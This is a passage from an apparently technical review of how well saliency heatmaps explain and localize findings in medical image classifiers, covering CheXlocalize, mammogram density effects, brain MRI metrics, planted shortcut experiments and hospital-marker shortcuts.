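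Both studies find that attention is a poor guide to what these models use, but their results also cast some doubt on each other's methods. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the effect of covering small patches as the correct measure of what the model uses. In the other study, occlusion maps overlapped by only 22% with the ImaGenome boxes, even though removing the finding from those boxes had changed the model's answer. A model can respond differently to covering a patch than to repainting a whole finding.

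### Removed and replaced with what?

The same map can pass or fail a removal test depending on what replaces the removed region, even when the classifier's formula is known. For example, the classifier that scores pneumothorax as 3 − 10b, where b is the brightness of the upper lung, gives a probability of 0.88 at the patient's brightness of 0.1. Painting the upper lung black raises the probability to 0.95. Replacing it with normal tissue, at a brightness of 0.4, lowers the probability to 0.27, and painting it white lowers it to 0.001. A map that marks the upper lung would therefore fail a deletion test that uses black and pass one that uses normal tissue.

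These results are all correct, but they describe different changes to the image. A good deletion score shows that the classifier's output depends on the highlighted regions when they are replaced in one particular way. A radiologist usually wants to know whether the classifier would still report a pneumothorax if this patient's lung were healthy. Replacing the regions with black squares cannot test this, and replacing them with realistic tissue tests it only to the extent that the generator draws the tissue correctly.

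## Comparison with regions marked by radiologists

A localization test compares the heatmap with an outline a radiologist has drawn around the disease. The test leaves the scan unchanged, so nobody has to choose a replacement for a removed region or run the classifier again.

The pointing game looks only at the map's highest point. If that point lies inside the outline, the map scores a hit, and the hit rate is the share of scans with a hit. Intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area covered, needs a cut-off that turns the map into a marked area:

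IoU = |map ∩ outline| / |map ∪ outline|

The share of the map's positive importance that falls inside the outline needs no cut-off.

### What a map scores without any information

All three measures depend on the size of the disease. Take a cancer that covers 1.3% of a breast and an enlarged heart that covers a quarter of a radiograph. A map with no information might have its highest point at a random pixel, mark the whole image, or give every pixel the same value. A reasonably good map might show an evenly bright patch over 10% of the image, centred on the disease and with its highest point in the middle. They would score:

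| Measure | Cancer: no information | Cancer: good patch | Heart: no information | Heart: good patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1.3% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.013 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Share inside the outline | 1.3% | 13% | 25% | 100% |

A hit rate of 30% would be far above chance for the cancer but barely above chance for the heart. The good patch covers the cancer completely, but its IoU is lower than the IoU for the heart of a map that marks the whole radiograph. An average over several diseases therefore combines scores that are not on the same scale.

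Many studies count a near miss as a hit, which makes a random hit more likely. For example, if the breast has an area of 180 square centimetres in the image, a round cancer covering 1.3% of it has a radius of about 0.9 cm. Accepting points within 5 mm of the cancer raises the chance of a random hit from 1.3% to 3.2%. Diseases also have usual locations, so a map made without using the patient's scan can do better than a random one. In the tests by Arun and colleagues, the average of other patients' outlines scored higher than most heatmaps.

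Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, corrects for size by comparing how much importance each pixel gets inside and outside the outline. If E is the share of the map inside the outline and π is the lesion's share of the breast, the energy lift is

λ = log₂ [(E/π) / ((1 − E)/(1 − π))]

A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each bit doubles the ratio of importance per pixel inside the lesion to importance per pixel elsewhere. With 5% of the map on the small cancer, this ratio is about four, which is 2 bits. The map of the heart would need 57% inside the outline to reach the same score. Jaheen mixes in 1% of a uniform map because the logarithm is otherwise undefined when the lesion gets no importance. The score only partly corrects for lesion size, since the highest possible score is still greater for small lesions.

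### Heatmaps against a second group of radiologists

CheXlocalize, a collection of outlines for chest radiographs from CheXpert, made it possible to compare how well heatmaps and radiologists locate findings. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on a test set of 668 radiographs from 500 patients. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the single point that best represented each one. Their agreement with the first two was the human benchmark, which is a more realistic target than a perfect score because radiologists don't draw identical outlines.

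In 2022 the developers of CheXlocalize used it to test seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM meant to handle several separate regions better. Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the class score. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so the researchers compared that combination with the radiologists. They had told the benchmark radiologists which findings were present, so to be fair they did not count the classifier's missed findings against the maps.

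On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The IoU was significantly worse for five findings, significantly better for two and not clearly different for the other three. The hit rate was significantly worse for seven findings and significantly better for none.

Grad-CAM fell furthest below the radiologist benchmark on lung lesions, by 76.2% in IoU and 65.9% in hit rate. Its IoU was 128.1% above the radiologists' for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and was also higher for atelectasis. These findings often have vague borders. If two radiologists draw tight outlines of the same abnormality side by side, their IoU is low, and a large blob covering both outlines can score higher. The hit rate is less sensitive to borders, and on that measure Grad-CAM had no significant advantage for either finding.

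Support devices, such as chest tubes and pacemakers, gave the oddest result. The classifier recognised them with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its highest point landed on a device in only 35.5% of cases. The benchmark radiologists hit the devices more than 90% of the time. Tubes are thin and Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so the peak may fall beside the tube. The classifier may also use something that accompanies the devices, such as electrocardiogram wires, which the radiologists left out of their outlines and which patients ill enough to need a tube often have. Grad-CAM maps may therefore fail to reveal a chest-drain shortcut, because the peak could miss the drain even when the classifier relies on it.

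The researchers then looked at how the size and shape of a finding affected the IoU. They rescaled each characteristic from 0 for its lowest value to 1 for its highest and fitted a separate straight line for each. Along these lines, the IoU rose by 0.566 from the smallest findings to the largest, fell by 0.425 from the least elongated to the most, and fell by 0.256 from the shapes that best filled a rectangle to those that filled it worst. Part of the size effect is arithmetic, since a blob in roughly the right place overlaps more with a large outline. But the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was also widest for small findings and complex shapes.

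Maps also overlapped more with the outlines when the classifier was more confident. The rank correlation between its output and the IoU was 0.285 over all ten findings and 0.734 for pneumothorax, which had only 11 cases. The researchers suggest that heatmaps could be safer to use when the classifier makes a confident positive prediction. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the analysis included wrong predictions and blanked the map whenever the output fell below a cut-off. A missed finding therefore had both a low output and an IoU of zero, which produces a correlation even if confidence has no effect on the maps of correct predictions. When the researchers used hits instead of IoU and excluded missed findings, confidence was positively correlated with localization for only four of the ten findings.

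The maps that users see may be worse than these results suggest. The researchers averaged both the predictions and the maps over an ensemble of networks. The best single network had a lower IoU for all ten findings and a lower hit rate for six.

### Mammograms and the effect of breast density

A cancer on a mammogram is usually a much smaller target than a heart. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, collected mammograms from 1,496 women with breast cancer and 1,496 without. Three radiologists drew boxes around the cancers, guided by the pathology reports. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on three quarters of the women and tested the maps on the rest. They allowed a 15-pixel margin around each box on images of 512 by 512 pixels.

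Grad-CAM's highest point hit the cancer in 41% of cases, Eigen-CAM's in 35% and Grad-CAM++'s in 30%. The differences were not statistically significant, so Eigen-CAM, which does not use the class score, may do about as well on this test as the two methods that do. Cerekci and colleagues do not report a chance level. For a box of 50 by 50 pixels with the margin, a random pixel in the image would hit about 2% of the time, so the maps probably did far better than chance, though they missed most cancers.

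The hit rates were almost the same, at 41%, 36% and 31%, when only the 69% of cancers that the classifier detected were counted. The classifier's failures to detect cancers therefore don't explain most of the misses. By subtraction, Grad-CAM must also have hit around 40% of the cancers that the classifier called negative. This can happen because every map has a highest point, however low the classifier's score.

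Jaheen asked whether heatmaps are worse for some patients than for others. Dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide them. The study used 1,345 digitized film images of breasts with cancer from 751 patients. Radiologists had graded the breast as dense in 632 images and as not dense in 713. Three convolutional networks were trained to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, and each network's heatmaps were made only for images of patients outside its training data.

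Grad-CAM's highest point fell within 5 mm of the cancer for 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in the others. A random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so the hit rate expected by chance does not explain the difference. However, calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the cancers in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others. The maps located calcifications much less well than solid masses, with an energy lift 1.81 bits lower.

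Jaheen therefore adjusted the gaps for this case mix, including lesion type, lesion area, breast area, viewing angle and a rough indicator of the scanner. A negative number in the table means that the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers: unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap | Energy lift in bits: unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
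| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Case mix explained at least about half of every gap. In the study's main test, only occlusion kept a significant gap in energy lift, and most of that gap came from one of the three networks. The test assumed that case mix affects all three methods equally, which the data did not support. When Jaheen dropped this assumption, the gaps shrank to about −0.2 bits each and none was significant. The adjusted gaps in hits were also not significant after correction for the number of tests.

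Whether to adjust for lesion type is debatable. If dense tissue hides solid masses, radiologists will find relatively more calcifications in dense breasts. The difference in lesion types is then partly a result of density, and adjusting for it removes part of density's effect. Adjusting only for breast area, viewing angle and scanner left Grad-CAM with a gap of −0.51 bits. For a woman with dense breasts, the unadjusted hit rate of 44% is the relevant figure, because adjustment does not change the map she gets.

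Jaheen then filled in the cancer and its margin with the surrounding tissue, ran the classifier again, and recorded how far the calibrated score fell. Subtracting the average fall for areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast measures how much the classifier relies on the cancer in particular. This reliance was 0.34 points lower in dense breasts, and 0.24 lower after adjustment (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.46). The classifiers were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.820. If a classifier uses the cancer less, a faithful map should mark it less, so some of the gap in localization may reflect what the classifiers use rather than errors in the maps.

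Two controls help separate the causes. A simple filter that marks bright spots without any classifier scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the cancers there stand out less. Grad-CAM maps from networks with random weights had no density gap, so the gap depends on what the networks had learned. The data come from digitized films, and every image contains a lesion that a radiologist had found, so cancers that dense tissue hid completely are missing. Maps in a screening programme might do worse on those cancers.

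### Sixteen methods and six neurosurgeons

Brain MRI adds a complication, because one examination consists of several types of scan. Jin and colleagues studied four: T1, T1 with a contrast agent (T1C), T2 and FLAIR. One neurosurgeon told them that he or she spent 90% of the reading time on T1C. A useful map therefore has to mark the right place on the right type of scan. Their 2022 study weights the share inside the tumour outline by the importance of each scan type m:

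MSFI = Σ_m φ_m × (share of map m inside the outline) / Σ_m φ_m

Here φ_m is a Shapley value that measures how much the classifier's accuracy depends on the tumour in that type of scan. Suppose the four values are 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.4, and the shares inside the outline are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The score is 0.02 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.44. The third type of scan adds nothing despite its high share, because the classifier doesn't use the tumour there.

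The classifier distinguished lower-grade from higher-grade brain tumours with 87.8% accuracy. The 16 methods had average MSFI scores from 0.04 to 0.54, and scores varied widely between patients. Jin and colleagues also ran a deletion test and made an artificial dataset in which they knew what the classifier used. In that dataset, the tumour's shape matched the diagnosis 100% of the time on T1C and 70% of the time on FLAIR. On test images where the two shapes conflicted, the classifier's prediction matched the T1C shape 99% of the time and never matched the FLAIR shape. A faithful heatmap should therefore highlight the tumour on T1C.

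The table shows the method that did best in each column, with Grad-CAM for comparison. The deletion score is the advantage over removal in random order. The neurosurgeons' ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Share inside the outline | Deletion score | Neurosurgeons' rating | Score on artificial tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
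| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0 | 0.02 |

A different method came first on each test. LIME did best on deletion, but the neurosurgeons rated its maps near the bottom. They preferred SmoothGrad, which put only 3% of its importance where it belonged in the test with artificial tumours. Guided backpropagation did best on that test, although it had failed the weight-scrambling test of Adebayo and colleagues. Grad-CAM, the best method in the CheXlocalize comparison, came last in three columns. It produces one coarse map for all four types of scan, so it could not have shown that the classifier used T1C and ignored FLAIR.

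Jin and colleagues also checked whether maps were better placed when the prediction was correct. The MSFI differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions for 12 of the 16 methods. But the scores of the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor could learn little from a single map about whether the prediction was right.

### Training a classifier to have better-placed maps

If localization and faithfulness went together, a training change that improved one should also improve the other. Akter and colleagues tested this on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, using their training penalty for heatmaps that do not move with the image. The penalty also encourages heatmaps to differ between slices, and it does not use the tumour outlines.

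| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Share inside the outline | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

The penalty raised both localization measures for all three types of tumour. The last row comes from a test that removes whole superpixels in order of importance. The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between the five groups of patients tested, so faithfulness may not have changed. The researchers also trained each version with only one random seed.

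With ordinary training, only 7% of the maps for pituitary tumours had their highest point in the tumour, and only 3% of the importance fell inside the outlines. These localization scores were by far the worst, but the same tumours had by far the best deletion score (0.07) and region-removal score (0.91). Taken at face value, these results mean that the maps correctly marked what the classifier used, which was mostly the tissue outside the tumour. That tissue is known to indicate the tumour type in these images.

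Another explanation, at least as likely, is that the classifier tends to call any badly damaged image a meningioma, a different type of tumour. That would explain why, for meningiomas, deletion left the probability high (0.69 on average) and insertion raised it almost at once (0.96). The classifier's confidence in a pituitary tumour would then fall sharply whichever regions were removed, and the excellent deletion score would provide no information about the maps. Removing regions in random order would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but Akter and colleagues do not report that control.

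### Why overlap cannot establish faithfulness

The hit rate, the IoU and the share inside the outline are calculated from the map and the outline alone, without the classifier, so a map copied from an anatomy textbook could score well on all three. The CheXlocalize developers point out that a poor score is ambiguous too. The classifier may use the wrong region and the map may show this correctly, the classifier may use the diseased area while the map points elsewhere, or both may be at fault. In the second case, a hospital could reject a sound classifier because of a bad heatmap.

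A heatmap can also score well against a radiologist's outline while omitting evidence the classifier used. Akter and colleagues note that a classifier may use evidence both inside and outside a tumour. A map confined to the tumour would then have perfect localization but leave out the evidence outside it. The outline can also omit relevant evidence. For example, doctors recognise an enlarged heart partly by comparing it with the width of the chest, most of which lies outside any outline of the heart.

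To find out which explanation applies, researchers have to run the classifier on altered scans, as Jaheen did by filling in the cancers. If the score falls when the cancer is removed and the map had marked another area, the map missed evidence that the classifier used. If the score stays the same, the classifier may be relying on something else, or the filling may have left traces of the cancer. The test requires a believable replacement, which can be difficult to make, but only a few runs of the classifier for each outlined cancer.

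### Why localization still matters

Localization is the right thing to measure when radiologists use heatmaps to find disease. A radiologist who sees a red patch on a mammogram will look there for a cancer, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the patch is faithful to the classifier. If the heatmap's brightest point misses 56% of the cancers in dense breasts, the radiologist will often look in the wrong place first. This is an ordinary use of heatmaps, since many large vendors of chest-radiograph software already mark the location of findings.

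The right measure depends on how the heatmap will be used. A radiologist needs a high hit rate to know where to look and a good IoU to measure a tumour. An average over all findings can hide a failure on small ones, where help finding disease would be most valuable. In CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM came closest to or surpassed the radiologists on some large or hazy findings and did worst on lung lesions, which are small and easy to overlook.

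If the only purpose is to locate disease, a network trained on outlines is probably better than a heatmap, as it was in the tests by Arun and colleagues. The main argument for a heatmap is that it might also explain the prediction. A developer who chooses or trains a heatmap for localization alone may lose that explanation without noticing.

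## Experiments with planted signals whose location is known

A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, but the classifier may use something else in the image. Researchers can therefore plant a signal at a known location. For example, they can add a hospital's text tag to the scans with one diagnosis and leave the other scans unchanged. A classifier trained on these scans can learn to respond to the tag, and the researchers then check whether the heatmap highlights the tag's pixels.

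Before judging any map, researchers have to confirm that the classifier uses the tag, because training on tagged scans doesn't guarantee that it will. If the disease is easy to recognise without the tag, or if only a fifth of the diseased scans have one, the classifier may largely ignore it. A map that leaves out the tag would then be correct, but researchers who skipped the check would count it as a failure.

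The check is to run the classifier on the same scans with and without the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, summarized the result as a spurious score. They took untagged scans that the classifier did not assign to the tagged class, added the tag, and recorded the share that switched to that class. If 180 of 200 scans switch, the score is 0.90. They counted a model as relying on a signal if it scored above 0.85, and compared it with models that scored below 0.1 for every signal. They left out models in between, so their results provide little evidence about classifiers that use a shortcut only some of the time. Even a score of 1 shows only that adding the tag is enough to change the answer, and the classifier may also use other features.

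### Three artefacts on chest radiographs

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert radiographs with one of three planted artefacts. These were a hospital tag in the lower left corner; bright vertical lines, which foreign material in the imaging equipment can cause; and a slanting block over the lower part of the image, which the researchers had seen on many real CheXpert radiographs.

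They added the artefact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the radiographs with an enlarged heart, and to none of the others. The test radiographs had the artefact in the same proportions, so relying on it improved the measured performance. The AUROC rose with the proportion and almost reached 1 when every radiograph of an enlarged heart had the artefact.

The researchers applied guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation to a ResNet-50 and compared them with the built-in maps of Attri-Net. They used only radiographs whose predicted class changed when the artefact was added or removed, up to 100 for each test. One measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that are among the top 10% of the map's pixels. A random map would score about 0.1, and the score cannot reach 1 if the artefact covers more than a tenth of the image. The other measure is the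 correlation between the maps with and without the artefact, which should be low because the prediction has changed.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both measures. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but had trouble with the lines. Sun and colleagues explain that SHAP scores whole regions of the image, and a small tag is likely to fit inside the highlighted ones. Only Attri-Net's maps showed the lines recognisably. Guided backpropagation marked the artefact about equally whether or not the training data had contained it.

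That last result is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it seems. Sun and colleagues expect a good map to leave out the artefact when the training data had none, but they appear to have again kept only radiographs whose prediction changed with the artefact. The classifier's output on those radiographs did depend on the artefact, even though it was absent from the training data, so a faithful map should mark it.

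The comparison between SHAP and Attri-Net also involves two different classifiers. When the artefact was present, SHAP tended to mark only the artefact, while Attri-Net also marked features of the enlarged heart. Both maps could be right if ResNet-50 relied on the artefact alone and Attri-Net used both. The researchers, who also developed Attri-Net, recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary network. However, unlike the researchers, who had planted the artefact themselves, a hospital usually doesn't know which artefact to look for.

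### When the user does not know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues studied this harder case. They used hand radiographs in five age groups, knee radiographs with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted signal was a text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background, always linked to a single class. They measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between each map and an ideal map that shows only the planted signal. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from models that relied on the tag and the second from models that didn't, both tested on tagged images.

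| Method | Hands: relies on tag, doesn't | Knees: relies on tag, doesn't | Dogs: relies on tag, doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

Maps from models that ignored the tag often scored nearly as high, so the first scores alone do not show that the maps can reveal a tag or that guided backpropagation does it best. On the dog photographs, the input gradient even came closer to the ideal map when the model did not use the tag. The researchers conclude that the maps tend to give false positives. Part of the similarity may come from the measure, because the ideal map is blank outside the tag and any mostly dark map matches it over a large area.

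Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at scans without one, where there is no tag for the map to mark. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of the two kinds of model on untagged images. For hands, the SSIM was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. The researchers still take the results as a sign that the maps would not alert a user. The difference would be of little use anyway, because a user normally has no clean version of the model to compare. Even two sound networks can produce dissimilar maps, as Arun and colleagues found when they retrained theirs.

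The blurred background was harder to detect even for someone who knew about it. For models that relied on the blur, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.13 to 0.21 on hands, 0.13 to 0.31 on knees and 0.29 to 0.35 on dogs. Another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hands, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The ideal map may also be too strict a standard here, because it covers the whole background. A classifier could recognise the blur from a few patches, and a faithful map would then mark only those.

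The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, participants who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible planted signals. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject these classifiers.

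Only one group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. These participants knew about the possible signals and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a tag. The user has to supply example images of the concept, so TCAV works only for someone who already suspects the tag. That person could also test the suspicion directly, without any map, by adding the tag to some scans and running the classifier again.

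### Watermarks with and without information

Clark and colleagues examined false alarms more closely in their experiment with watermarked photographs of cats and dogs. They had 4,800 photographs of each animal and trained networks under three conditions. In the class-linked condition, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the class-independent condition, half of each did, and in the third condition none did. They tested every network on photographs from all three conditions, with these AUROCs:

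| Watermarks in training | Tested with class-linked watermarks | Tested with class-independent watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Class-independent | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row confirms that the networks used the watermark as a shortcut, since their performance fell sharply when it no longer indicated the animal. The class-independent networks did about equally well on all three tests.

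The researchers then made a watermarked and a clean copy of each test photograph and computed heatmaps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, which is closely related to guided backpropagation. They divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 with a watermark and around 1 without one in every training condition.

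Across the three conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether training had been class-linked or class-independent explained only 2% or 3%. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance after class-linked training than after class-independent training, but the difference was much too small to recognise in a single map. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, also marked the watermarks.

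Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow conspicuous features of the test image rather than what the network has learned. However, the networks might respond to a watermark without treating it as a sign of a dog. In the last row of the table, the networks trained without watermarks did worst when most watermarks were on dogs, which suggests that a watermark shifted their output towards "cat". This is weak evidence because the scores varied between networks. If watermarks did shift the output, a faithful map of these networks should highlight them.

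The class-independent networks are a better test because watermarks hardly affected their performance, but these networks may still have used the watermarked area. To recognise an ear under a translucent watermark, a network may have to compensate for the extra brightness. Parts of the watermark would then act as suppressors, and a map that marks them would be faithful to the network.

The researchers used absolute values, which discard the signs and may also hide a real difference between the networks. For example, the four pixels of a tiny watermark could contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 to the "dog" score in one network, and 0.5, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.4 in another. The watermark would add 1.8 to the first score and nothing to the second, but the absolute values would add up to 1.8 in both. Signed maps might therefore distinguish the two networks better. Comparing each map with the change in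 the class score when the watermark is added would help to test this.

When the brightness coding was inverted, so that 0 stood for white, the methods gave conflicting results that are harder to explain by what the networks learned. Deconvolution and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation still gave the watermarked area extra importance, while Gradient SHAP and the other version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave it less importance than the same area without a watermark. Inverting the coding does not change the photograph or the task, so it should not reverse the result. This is good evidence that some of the methods are flawed.

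A heatmap that highlights a watermark is weak evidence that the classifier has learned a shortcut, because the heatmap looks much the same when the classifier hasn't learned one. In a well-known case from 2019, a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that separated horses from cars in the training data. The watermark was linked to the class, but a similar heatmap might have highlighted it even if it had not been.

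These experiments used everyday photographs, and Grad-CAM was not among the five methods tested. SHAP's success on the radiographs does not contradict their results, because the version used there hides regions and runs the classifier again, while Gradient SHAP averages gradients. LIME also hides regions but did less well on the radiographs, so hiding regions is not enough to make a method succeed.

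### Artificial lesions in brain MRI

A planted signal can also resemble a disease. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, added three to five bright spots to MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults. The spots imitated white matter hyperintensities, which are common in ageing brains. In each slice the spots were either all round or all irregular, and the classifier had to distinguish the two kinds of slice.

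The researchers started from VGG-16 networks trained on another task, either recognising everyday objects or telling men's brain scans from women's. They retrained different numbers of layers on the lesions. To score a map, they took as many of its highest-valued pixels as there were lesion pixels and calculated the share that lay inside lesions. They scored maps for 2,371 slices that all the networks had classified correctly.

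For every method, the scores for individual slices ranged from very good to very poor, even when the network was highly accurate overall. More accurate networks tended to produce better maps. Among equally accurate networks, those first trained on brain scans produced better maps than those first trained on everyday photographs. With deconvolution, the photograph-trained networks often produced a regular grid over the brain instead of marking the lesions. Map quality therefore depended partly on earlier training, which a radiologist would have no way to see.

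A map can score low even if it correctly shows what the network used. All the lesions in a slice have the same type of shape, so the network could classify the slice from just one of them. Suppose a slice has four lesions of 100 pixels each and the network uses only one. A faithful map would mark that lesion, but the other 300 of its top 400 pixels might lie anywhere, giving a score as low as 0.25. The study controls which pixels carry information about the class, but it does not test which of them each network used. Filling in one lesion at a time and rerunning the network would test this.

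### Steering the map away from distractions

If a misplaced map reveals a shortcut, training a classifier to produce better-placed maps should make it work better at a new hospital. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) first tested this on artificial images with one or two crosses. In the training images, the position of a small box, in the lower left or right corner, indicated the number of crosses. The researchers swapped the positions in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the box and got an AUROC of 0 on the test images.

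They compared five remedies, all of which used outlines of the relevant region during training:

- Masking shuffles the pixels outside the outline.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the masked and the original image.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those responses apart, and the classifier to prevent it.
- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalise gradients outside the outline.

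On the artificial images, all five methods reduced the reliance on the box, and all except masking also moved the maps away from it. The masked networks performed well on the test images, although their maps still marked the box, which they had never seen intact in training. This resembles the watermark result and shows that a map can mark a distraction that the network does not use as a clue.

On real radiographs, the link between better maps and better performance largely disappeared. In one experiment, the classifier had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of either the healthy or the diseased training images came from one of two imaging centres. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images were taken with the X-ray beam passing through the chest in the same direction. The researchers reversed each relationship in the test images. The table shows the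 test AUROC and the overlap (IoU) between Integrated Gradients maps and the relevant region.

| Training | Imaging centre: AUROC | Overlap | Beam direction: AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masking | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
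| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the pneumonia experiment, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask improved the overlap but left the classifier no better than guessing. In the heart experiment, ActDiff and GradMask greatly improved the maps but raised the AUROC by only 0.03 and 0.04. The AUROC had been 0.93 when the disease was not linked to the imaging centre.

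Viviano and colleagues now doubt that heatmaps can show whether a classifier will fail on new data. Their results show that a heatmap's overlap with the diseased region is a poor guide to this, at least with small datasets and such extreme reversals. The results are weaker evidence about whether heatmaps are faithful, because a different imaging centre or beam direction changes the whole radiograph, including the part inside the outline. A classifier could use the shortcut inside the outline, and a faithful heatmap would then look well placed.

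Rewarding a classifier for placing importance inside the diseased region can steer it away from a shortcut that is a compact mark outside that region. In an Attri-Net experiment, this reduced the classifier's reliance on a planted tag.

### Signals without an outline

Planted marks are easier to study than most natural shortcuts. A planted tag usually has a fixed appearance and a sharp edge, and the researchers have the same scan with and without it. Chest drains, a natural shortcut, vary in shape and position and may cross the collapsed lung, and removing one from a radiograph requires guessing what was behind it. A method that misses a planted tag will probably struggle with drains too, but one that finds the tag may still miss a drain.

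Differences in contrast or noise between scanners have no outline, so it is unclear which pixels a correct map should mark. Clark and colleagues tested one such signal, the lightness of a whole photograph. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs, so the researchers could measure how much importance each method assigned to lightness, regardless of location.

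Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use it. Deconvolution did better, giving lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only in networks trained with the class-linked change. This test would not transfer directly to radiographs, which have a single brightness value per pixel and no separate lightness input.

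Even without a heatmap, the networks' reliance on lightness was obvious from their AUROC, which was 0.968 when lightness was linked to the class in the test images and 0.643 when it was not.

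## Audits of classifiers that learned clinical shortcuts

When researchers plant a shortcut, they can compare matching scans with and without it. Auditors rarely have such pairs for a real shortcut, and they may not suspect it exists. They have therefore used heatmaps alongside generated images, edited scans and tests at other hospitals.

### Markers that identify the hospital

In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest radiographs and found that the networks often did worse at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. One possible reason was the small metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show the patient's left or right side. Its style differs between hospitals, so a network can use it to recognise the hospital, which helps predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at one hospital than at another.

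Suppose a dataset has 1,000 radiographs from each of two hospitals, and pneumonia is present in 300 from the first and 20 from the second. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every radiograph from the first a higher score than any from the second. Its AUROC is 0.76, although within either hospital it cannot tell patients with pneumonia from those without.

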